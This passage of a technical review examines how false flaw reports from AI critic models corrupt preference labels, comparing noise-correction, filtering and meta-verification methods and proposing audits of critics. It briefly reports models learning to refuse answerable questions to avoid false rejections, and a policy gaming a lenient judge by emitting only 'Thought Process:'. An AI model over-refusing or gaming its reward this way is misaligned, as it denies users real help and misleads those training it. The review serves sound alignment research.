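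The gains were smaller with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues' correction scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated reward models' error rates from answers with known labels, and their correction raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. However, their training left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score of uncorrected training on noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the correction's advantage might have been smaller against a baseline with clipping.

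Both corrections also treat a verifier's errors on different answers as independent. An audit in the same review found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although question difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

### A filter based on similar answers

Some newer methods target noise that varies with content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, which tries to leave wrong labels out of training. It represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions by optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is small when the two texts are similar and the label agrees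 with the prediction. The method leaves a set share of the data unmatched, so it drops the labels that disagree most with the predictions for similar answers.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on simpler noise than it is designed to handle. They labelled single answers as good or bad, with no comparisons between answers, then flipped labels at rates that depended only on the original label (class-conditional noise). With 20% of labels flipped in each direction, SelectiveRM raised the share of variation that the reward model explained from 0.087 to 0.308 on one dataset and from 0.642 to 0.772 on another. Forward correction reached only 0.116 and 0.668. Results were similar with unequal flip rates of 10% and 20%. Policies trained on SelectiveRM's rewards also gave somewhat safer answers, although the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle errors concentrated in one kind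 of answer.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels in public datasets are wrong:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions. The two highest, for HH-RLHF and SHP, may be too high because those datasets record which of two answers won, while the method needs a label for each answer on its own. A decent answer that lost to a better one could then look mislabelled. The low figures may also miss errors. If a critic wrongly marked down the same kind of answer throughout a dataset, the model would learn to predict those labels, and Cleanlab would probably flag few of them.

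### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depended on content. They scored each pair using the two answers' lengths, perplexities and implied rewards, and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8. The score was the same in either order, so it did not depend on which answer was better. They gave FA-DPO's flip-rate model only the lengths, to imitate a developer who doesn't know everything that causes errors.

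The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model ranked clean test pairs correctly after training. HH_Golden is a version of the HH data in which the better answer is usually easy to recognize.

| Training method | UltraFeedback, 10% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, 10% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 61.8% | 51.9% | 93.5% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 62.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.9% |
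| Robust DPO | 65.9% | 47.7% | 96.7% | 56.8% |
| ROPO | 64.9% | 54.1% | 93.3% | 62.0% |
| FA-DPO | 67.2% | 70.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

On HH_Golden, label errors didn't average out under ordinary DPO. Its accuracy was 93.5% with 10% of labels flipped, 83.5% with 20%, 73.3% with 30% and 58.6% with 40%. A model that learned every recorded label, including the wrong ones, would score about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The corrections that assume one flip rate for the whole dataset barely helped at 40%, and robust DPO did worse than no correction on both datasets.

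FA-DPO's success is impressive, but the label flips it corrected were unusually easy to undo. The rule reversed every label in the affected group, so a developer who finds the group can recover the correct labels by reversing them again. In the worked pair of a detailed and a hedged answer, false reports flip only some of the labels in each direction, so no simple reversal works.

FA-DPO also depended on a warm-up period for its flip-rate model. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, depending on the training schedule, to between 97% and 99%.

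Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a wider range of error patterns in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots instead of language models. A program labeled which of two recordings of a robot's movements had the higher true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10 to 40% of the labels. Some patterns concentrated the flips on pairs of similar recordings, and others on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. The researchers assume that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on which recording is better.

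RIME, a leading method for removing noise, trusts labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that disagree strongly. The study compared it with three methods that don't remove noise. RIME failed to come first in 94% of settings on a running task, 63% on a two-legged walking task and 56% on a four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of settings, so RIME did worse than that only on the running task.

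RIME did very badly under some patterns of label noise. With 40% of labels flipped, its average total reward was 309 when the flips were random and 2 when they fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. The theorem by Menon and colleagues that noise near ties preserves the ranking doesn't cover this case, because it assumes flip rates below one half and this pattern reversed every label in the affected group. The pairs may not have been near ties either, since two recordings that a half-trained reward model can't tell apart may differ greatly in quality.

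Content-dependent errors can also do less harm than random ones. When Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the rater in a pole-balancing task, it got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, mostly between nearly identical images. The robot still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a total reward of −201, where 0 is roughly the best possible. With the same share of random flips, the total reward was −2,237. Nothing they tried worked in a harder task with a soccer ball.

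### Why discarding high-loss examples fails

Many denoising methods, including RIME and in part SelectiveRM, assume that wrong labels have a high loss. This is reasonable for scattered mistakes, because the predictions of a reward model that has learned the general pattern will differ from those labels. But a high loss only shows that a label doesn't match the model's prediction. If false reports have shaped what the model learned, the correct labels may be the ones with a high loss.

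Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs like the worked pair, and 60% of the clean labels favour the detailed answer. After false reports have flipped some labels, and the reward model has fitted the result, the dataset looks like this:

| Recorded winner | Labels | Wrong labels | Loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 445 | 19 (4%) | 0.81 |
| Hedged answer | 555 | 174 (31%) | 0.59 |

The labels with the higher loss are nearly all correct. If a developer knew that 193 labels were wrong but not which ones, and discarded the 193 with the highest loss, all the discarded labels would be wins for the detailed answer, and about 185 would be correct. The share of wrong labels in the remaining data would rise from 19% to 23%, and the hedged answer's share of wins would rise from 56% to 69%. Reversing those labels instead, as RIME does, would raise the hedged answer's share to 75%.

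SelectiveRM's comparison with similar answers wouldn't solve this. A detailed answer marked down because of a false report will have many detailed neighbours that were also marked down, so its label will look consistent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clean labels are more consistent with the content than wrong ones, and that this assumption may fail when noise resembles a systematic clean pattern.

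Li and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They flipped the labels for which the wrong answer best matched the reward model's predictions, to make the errors hard for RIME to find. On the running task with 40% of labels flipped, total reward was 26, compared with 309 for random flips. But on the two-legged walking task, these flips did less harm than random ones at every noise level, perhaps because a wrong label that agrees with the model's prediction changes the model little.

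A filter could still work if its predictions came from a model trained on clean comparisons. Such a model would give the detailed answer a 60% chance of winning, so the labels favouring the hedged answer would have the higher loss. Most of those labels would still be correct, since 381 of the 555 are honest preferences, but discarding some of them would move the reward model towards favouring the detailed answer, as it should.

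### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

*Checking the Checkers* describes work by Zhu and Kang in which forward correction failed even when they supplied the true noise rates. They trained models on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so for an affected problem the checker rejected the correct answer and rewarded a wrong one that the model already tended to give. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Verifying the labels again was the only remedy that worked.

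The failure probably comes from averaging error rates across problems. If 30% of the problems have a wrong reference answer, the checker wrongly rejects roughly 30% of correct answers overall, but these errors are all on the affected problems, where it rejects every correct answer. The learning signal on those problems points in the wrong direction, and a correction based on the average rate can only change its size.

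False flaw reports are less extreme, because critics don't flag every good answer and raters dismiss some of the reports. But the same problem arises whenever the reports reverse a majority, as in the worked pair. Zhu and Kang's noise depends on which answer is correct, so their experiment is probably the closest of the verifier experiments to a critic that repeatedly makes the same false complaint.

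### Reward models built for robustness

Another group of methods is meant to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features of an answer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested three of them in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model to answer certain prompts with either good responses that mentioned the word "AI" or poor responses that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

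These labels were not wrong, so the experiment does not involve label noise in the strict sense. GPT-4.1 preferred the better response, and when two responses had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The experiment is still relevant because a feature that raters don't value predicts which answer wins, which is a similar problem for the reward model.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred a response containing "AI" to an otherwise similar one without it. It also shows the highest share of responses containing "AI" that a policy reached when trained on that reward model. The share was 19% before training.

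| Reward model | Prefers the version with "AI" | Highest share of responses with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

How each method works helps explain the results. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the preference label, so it keeps the keyword, which does help. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which can cancel their separate mistakes but not one they all share. RRM adds artificial pairs in which the losing answer is one that won on a different prompt. Many of these losing answers contain "AI", so the keyword becomes a much weaker sign of a winning answer.

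RRM's approach might reduce a general preference for hedging, but it would also weaken a preference that raters really hold. Both InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword but reduced quality. InfoRM's policies beat the starting model at most 64% of the time and RRM's at most 70%, compared with more than 90% for WARM. Hahm and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the strong link between the keyword and quality. With false flaw reports, the unwanted feature would make answers less useful, so the trade-off might well be smaller.

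When Hahm and colleagues mixed keyword pairs into ordinary preference data, best-of-$N$ selection favoured the keyword about as strongly as in the original experiment, even when these pairs made up only 5% of the data. They also used reward models trained on the biased data to train two language models that did not already associate the keyword with quality. The effect was much smaller there, with the share of responses containing "AI" rising from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

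### What a trial on critique data would need

In fairness to loss correction, none of the methods that failed had any information about critiques. FA-DPO did well when its features were related to the flips, even with some of those features missing. A correction with separate error rates for the two flip directions could estimate those rates from which answer the critic flagged, what kind of flaw it reported and how many claims each answer makes.

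To test it, researchers would need comparisons whose better answer they know without relying on the critic, such as programs with thorough tests. The detailed answer should be better in half of the pairs and the hedged one in the other half. With 500 comparisons in each half, they could measure a flip rate of 29.0% to within about 4 percentage points and one of 4.7% to within about 2. They would also need to keep every critique that a rater read and to check the "known" answers. When Zhu and Kang collected answers that a model had supposedly got wrong, 16.4% turned out to be correct.

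The researchers could then train reward models on clean labels, uncorrected labels, labels with an order-blind correction and labels with separate estimated rates. Training another model with the true separate rates would show whether a failure came from the correction itself or from poor estimates. They should report accuracy separately for the two halves of the data, because a correction that simply favoured detail would do well on one half and badly on the other, and an overall average could hide this.

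The trial would also have to train policies, because accuracy at ranking answers poorly predicts the quality of the answers a policy writes. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% lowered ordinary DPO's ranking accuracy from 58.6% to 51.9%, yet the win rate of its answers rose from 56.4% to 64.4%.

Flip rates can also change during training. One verifier in *Checking the Checkers* rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A policy that learns to hedge makes fewer claims that the critic could wrongly flag. Researchers would therefore have to re-estimate the rates whenever they collected comparisons from a new version of the policy.

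Even if such a correction worked, it would be worth using only if it took less work than removing the false reports. One clear advantage is that people need to check only a sample of critiques to estimate the error rates, whereas removing the false reports requires checking every critique. Most of that advantage disappears if a model can do the checking reliably and with little compute.

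## The case for correcting the critic, and how strict it should be

A false flaw report is much easier to correct before it becomes a label. If the critic writes that program A's loop runs one step too far, anyone can run the program with n = 3, see that it correctly returns 6, and delete the complaint. Once the dataset records only "B beats A", there is no specific complaint to test. Correcting the loss then requires estimates of the flip rates, and Im and Grigas proved that these can't be estimated from noisy labels alone when the rates depend on content.

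Correcting the critic can go wrong if whoever checks its reports makes mistakes, or if the critic ends up reporting so little that it misses real flaws. Developers therefore need a reliable way to check critiques and must decide how strict the critic should be.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, describes the best-known method. Its verifier reads a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale. At first, the developers rewarded the verifier for using the right format and for giving a score $s'$ close to the expert's score $s$:

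$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

The list of issues had no effect on this reward. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by a number that could be zero. If a verifier misses this error, objects to a sound induction step instead, and also gives 0, it earns the full reward, so training reinforces the invented objection. Invented flaws are less of a problem with perfect proofs, because a verifier that invents one and lowers the score to 0.5 loses half its reward. But many comparisons are between two imperfect answers, and an invented flaw in the better one can still flip the label.

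To close this loophole, the developers asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses. The experts judged whether the reported issues existed and whether they justified the score. The developers then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

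A correct score with a completely invented reason now gets no reward. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself gave these grades, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier grades highly. The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the method would mainly help when a rater reads the critique, because a better explanation for the same score has no effect on a policy trained only on the score.

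The developers also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. They generated several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier ran several checks on each analysis that reported an issue. An analysis counted only if most of its checks confirmed it. A proof received a low score if enough confirmed analyses supported that score, and a 1 if no analysis was confirmed. The developers sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. If each check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five independent checks does so only 6% of the time, but the rate stays at 20% if all five checks always make the same mistakes.

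A meta-verifier also enforces a standard of strictness. The DeepSeek rubric takes off half a point for omitted details and requires a proof of any result the author cites from a paper. Under those rules, a complaint that many mathematicians would call a nitpick is valid. This could be a serious limitation, because strong models' false complaints are often of this kind. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and 94 of those rejections were over-strict. A meta-verifier that checks only whether a step is missing would confirm many such complaints, so it also has to check whether the missing step matters.

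### Other ways to check a critique

*CAPE* (2025) applies meta-verification to each reported issue separately and drops any that scores below a threshold. It reports that verifiers hallucinated issues 19% of the time without this check and 4% with it. In the worked pair, a similar drop in false flags, from 5% to 1% per claim, would leave only close preferences at risk of reversal. A strict threshold could also discard reports of real flaws, so a developer should measure both effects.

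Sound reasons may matter even when the verdicts are equally accurate. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37 to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3-14B for 20 to 40%. The same policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. The two reward models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse.

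Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give both the right verdict and the right reason. On one benchmark, 29% of the reasons from a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way were unsound, compared with 47% for a model rewarded only for its verdicts. The reference reasons came from Gemini 3 Pro. For datasets that had only preference labels, Gemini was given each label and asked to explain it. If a false report of a flaw had flipped the label, Gemini would have had to justify the wrong choice and might well have invented the same flaw.

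Models judge critiques more accurately when they have a human critique for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of judging whether a critique was sound on 49 hand-labelled examples. Without a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models measured how well a critique's main points matched a human one, accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73% respectively. The sample is small and current models are probably better, but a weak meta-verifier (a model that checks critiques) can be worse than none.

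How a method measures agreement with human reasons also matters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by average precision, which gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the list. If a human gives two reasons and a judge lists both, then adds three invented ones, the judge still scores 1 because average precision doesn't count anything after the last match. If the invented reasons come first, the judge scores 0.33. The measure therefore discourages putting invented reasons first but not adding them at the end, where a rater may still read them.

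Rules can replace the checking model in some cases. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to find errors in images by drawing a box around each one. A formula measured how much each box overlapped with the correct one, and these models did about as well as models whose written explanations were graded by a language model. A box shows where the error is but not whether the model understood it. For text, a simple search could check whether a passage the critic quotes appears in the answer, which would have caught the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

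Zhang and colleagues also found that training the verdict and the explanation as separate tasks improved the verdicts, while combining their rewards barely helped. With a combined reward, the model receives no credit for a good explanation unless it gets the verdict right.

The simplest filter keeps only critiques that agree with human preferences, as Yu and colleagues do in Critic-RM by comparing average scores. A false report can pass this filter. Suppose four critiques give the preferred answer 8, 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the 3 is due to a false report. The average is 6.5, so the pair stays in the data as long as the other answer averages less. Yu and colleagues then ask the same language model to summarize the critiques or keep the best ones, which should remove isolated mistakes but not those the model tends to repeat.

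Agreement with the label is weak evidence that a critique is sound, since Wang and colleagues found that correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques. The filter also depends on the accuracy of the human labels. If the labelers had read the critic's false reports before choosing, the filter would keep the critiques that misled them.

### Teaching a critic what a sound answer looks like

A critic that sees mostly flawed answers in training may learn to expect flaws. The developers of *AdvancedMathBench* met this problem while building their own proof verifier, and tested each change on 94 held-out proofs:

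| Training or checking method | Correct proofs wrongly rejected | Wrong proofs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| Plus more hard proofs labelled by experts | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| Plus about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Plus a requirement that eight passes all approve | 20.6% | 15.0% |

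Rewarding sound reasons helped the verifier catch bad proofs but hardly reduced wrongful rejections. The extra expert labels made wrongful rejections more common, because most of the hard proofs were flawed. The largest improvement came from having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then adding the repaired proofs as examples of correct work. With only 94 test proofs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in wrongful rejections from 43.2% to 18.6% is large enough that it is probably real.

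CriticGPT's training data had a similar imbalance, because McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on code with planted bugs. Those bugs are useful, since they report that critics trained only on unmodified code performed much worse. But the *AdvancedMathBench* result suggests also adding many verified flawless answers, for which the only good critique is one that reports no errors.

### Choosing how many flaws to report

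Developers can also adjust a trained critic's strictness. CriticGPT used a search procedure for this. The procedure forced the critic to begin by quoting part of the program, sampled four continuations and kept the two that a reward model scored highest. It then forced another quotation and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. This produced 28 candidate critiques, from which it chose the one with the highest value of

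$$\text{reward-model score} + \text{bonus} \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, another has four comments and a score of 1.4, and a third has five comments and a score of 0.8. The procedure chooses the critique with two comments if the bonus is 0.1 per comment, the one with four if it is 0.5, and the one with five if it is 0.8. A higher bonus catches more real bugs but also lets in more invented ones. Because the procedure forces at least one quotation, it is poorly suited to flawless programs, where the critic should say nothing. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best preference labels.

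OpenAI's later code reviewer put precision first, meaning the share of reported problems that are real. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They weigh each comment by its expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

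Setting this to zero gives the confidence a reviewer needs before commenting:

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose catching a bug saves 10 units of work, checking a comment takes 1, and a false alarm wastes another 3. The reviewer should then comment when the bug is more than 31% likely to be real. If a false alarm wastes 10 units instead of 3, the threshold rises to 55%. A critic for preference labels needs a different calculation, because its false alarms can flip a label as well as waste time.

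Developers can use written instructions to tell the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems, or as many as possible. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code helped it both find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Extra computing time mostly reduced false alarms too.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Many of the comments were therefore useful, but people sometimes act on false reports, so this rate doesn't directly measure precision.

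### Unanimous approval

In its last step, the *AdvancedMathBench* verifier accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all approve it. This makes sense when a subtle error is likely to escape most passes. But if each pass wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, and the passes make independent mistakes, the share of correct proofs that fail is

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 34\%$$

The real verifier's passes were far from independent. As the table shows, requiring unanimity raised wrongful rejections only from 18.6% to 20.6%, whereas independent passes with an 18.6% error rate would have rejected 81% of correct proofs. The verifier evidently kept rejecting the same proofs, so majority voting would still have rejected most of them. Repeated rejections of the same kind of answer are also the most likely to act as a penalty in training.

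DeepSeek's labelling method, by contrast, counts an objection only if a meta-verifier confirms it. If each of eight passes wrongly objects to 5% of correct proofs, and the meta-verifier confirms a fifth of those objections, only about 8% of correct proofs are rejected, even when a single confirmed objection is enough to reject a proof. This again assumes that the mistakes are independent.

Pooling every complaint from several critiques would be risky when raters compare answers. Suppose raters judging the worked pair see all the flaws reported in eight independent critiques. The detailed answer then has a 98% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 56% for the hedged answer. If raters respond as before, the detailed answer needs the support of 76% of raters to win most recorded comparisons, up from 68%.

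### Whether accepting bad work is worse than rejecting good work

Many researchers would rather have a verifier that is too strict. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongful acceptances teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongful rejections "only withhold reward from good answers". *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) provides the main experimental support. In its code-generation experiment, mentioned earlier, random errors at $J = 0.3$ did less harm as wrongful rejections (a score of 16.0%) than as wrongful acceptances (14.6%). The 3-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

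The experiment covers only part of the range in the paper's theory. The training method divides each reward's distance from the group average by $\sigma$, the spread of rewards, so the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is $J/\sigma$. At the same $J$, the kind of error that leaves the rewards less spread out gives a stronger signal. The table applies the paper's formula to policies of different ability.

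| Answers the policy gets right | No errors | Only wrongful rejections, $J = 0.3$ | Only wrongful acceptances, $J = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 0.70 | 1.26 |

Wrongful rejections harm a weak policy less than wrongful acceptances do, because the few rewards it earns all go to correct answers. Wrongful rejections become the more harmful error once the policy is right more than half the time, a level that the models in the experiment never approached on average. Rad and colleagues also derive that the error rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ in training time $t$ without wrongful rejections, but only as $1/t$ with them. They cite these rates to support their experimental result, although the rates favour the opposite conclusion for a strong policy.

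A wrongful rejection also penalizes a correct answer, unless the verifier rejects the whole group, in which case it only withholds reward. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, four of them correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects one of the four. The average reward is 0.375, so every rejected answer gets an advantage of about −0.77, and training penalizes the correct answer as much as the incorrect ones.

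A better reason to fear wrongful acceptances is that a policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model judge that accepted certain stock phrases in place of an answer. A policy trained with this judge produced only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Ordinary leniency may be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training with weak test suites, which accept some incorrect programs, did not amplify wrong answers in any of three model families. *Checking the Checkers* lists the choice between high precision and high $J$ as an open disagreement.

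### Why comparisons are different

When a critic compares two answers, rejecting the better one rewards the worse one. The label "B beats A" raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount, whether the critic invented a flaw in A or missed a bug in B. The argument that rejection is the safer error therefore doesn't apply to preference labels.

A simple case shows how to balance the two errors. Suppose one answer has a serious flaw and the other has none, and the rater can't tell them apart without help. The critic catches the flaw with probability $d$ and invents one in the sound answer with probability $f$. If it flags only one answer, the rater picks the other, and otherwise the rater guesses. The chance of a correct label is then

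$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{d - f}{2}$$

Raising the rate at which a critic catches real flaws by one percentage point is worth exactly as much as lowering the rate at which it invents flaws by one point. A developer should therefore maximize the first rate minus the second, rather than optimize either one alone.

A milder critic works better on pairs where both answers are sound, because any flaw it reports in them is false. Suppose a stricter setting raises $d$ from 60% to 75% and $f$ from 5% to 15%. On pairs with one seriously flawed answer, correct labels rise from 77.5% to 80%. On pairs of sound answers, where raters would choose the better one 80% of the time without a critic, correct labels fall from 77% to 72%. The stricter setting therefore improves the dataset only if more than about two-thirds of the pairs contain a serious flaw. That share will fall as the policy improves, so a level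 of strictness that helped early in training can become too strict later. The case for a milder setting is stronger if the critic also flags detailed answers more often than hedged ones.

Strictness makes most sense when a verifier's verdict is the reward, the task has a definite answer, and the policy gains nothing by being vague. Competition mathematics and code with hidden tests meet these conditions, and the case for strictness is stronger while the policy is weak or if it can exploit a lenient verifier. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive reward models for training code generators on these grounds, though they warn that a policy trained too hard against one may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs". Strictness also suits a final check on software where one missed vulnerability could do serious damage.

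In open-ended answers, a policy can qualify a claim or leave it out, so wrongful rejections deserve at least as much weight as wrongful acceptances. Yue and Vance's models learned to refuse questions they could answer because refusing was safer than risking a false rejection. In critique-informed comparisons, the developer should start by weighting the two errors equally, then adjust the critic to the share of pairs that contain a serious flaw.

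### An audit of the critic

A team can measure $d$ and $f$ for its own critic before collecting any labels. An overall average isn't enough, because a critic that makes few false reports may still concentrate them on one kind of answer. Audits of other checkers have found large differences in reliability with trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a 41-point range among widely used mathematics verifiers, mainly because of how they handle spaces rather than how they interpret mathematical content.

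The audit needs answers that people have verified without help from the critic. For code, this means thorough tests and a careful review. For factual questions, it means checking every claim against a source. The team could start with 200 questions and prepare four flawless answers to each:

| Version | Length | Checkable claims | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 2 | None |
| Padded | Long | 2 | None |
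| Detailed | Long | 10 | None |
| Detailed and hedged | Long | 10 | Every claim qualified |

The padding should add no new claims and could, for example, restate the question. Comparing the short and padded versions shows the effect of length, and comparing the padded and detailed versions shows the effect of the number of claims. Adding qualifications to the same ten claims shows the effect of hedging. Someone has to verify each version again after rewriting, because a qualification can make a true statement misleading.

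The team would then plant one serious flaw in a copy of each answer and record its location. The flaws should be equally subtle in all four versions, and the team should lightly edit the flawless copies in a similar way so that the critic can't recognize planted flaws by their style. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training small models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program, and the task proved difficult.

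The critic should review every answer several times, with the same instructions and tools it will have when raters use it. Repeated runs show whether it makes scattered mistakes, which a second pass might remove, or keeps objecting to the same claim. People who don't know which answers contain planted flaws then sort the critic's objections into real flaws, true but trivial complaints and false reports. *Veritas* (2026), a system that audits the programs used to grade AI agents, has a useful checklist for this. It rejects findings that, for example, misread the code, mistake intended behaviour for a fault, invent numbers or overstate the severity. Where possible, it also runs a counterexample against the real program.

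The people who sort the critic's reports need testing too. *Veritas* tested its auditor on one correct grading program and one with a planted defect, and the auditor flagged only the defect. A team auditing a critic could similarly test its sorters by mixing in reports already known to be true or false.

For each version, the team should report how often the critic catches the planted flaw, how often it flags a flawless answer, and how many false reports it makes per claim. With 200 answers of each kind, the team could measure a false-report rate of 40% to within about 7 percentage points and a rate of 10% to within about 4. If the rate per claim is the same for padded and detailed answers, the critic treats every claim alike but will still penalize detail, as in the worked pair. If adding qualifications lowers the rate, the critic also favours hedging directly.

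The team could repeat the audit at several levels of strictness and choose the level that should produce the most correct labels, given how often real pairs contain serious flaws. If the results differ greatly between detailed and short answers, the team would have reason to check each reported flaw separately, or to train the critic on more detailed answers that people have verified as correct. To turn false-report rates into flip rates, the team would also have to measure how often raters believe the reports. It should repeat the audit on answers from each new version of the policy, since a critic that is reliable on the old answers may not be reliable on the new ones.
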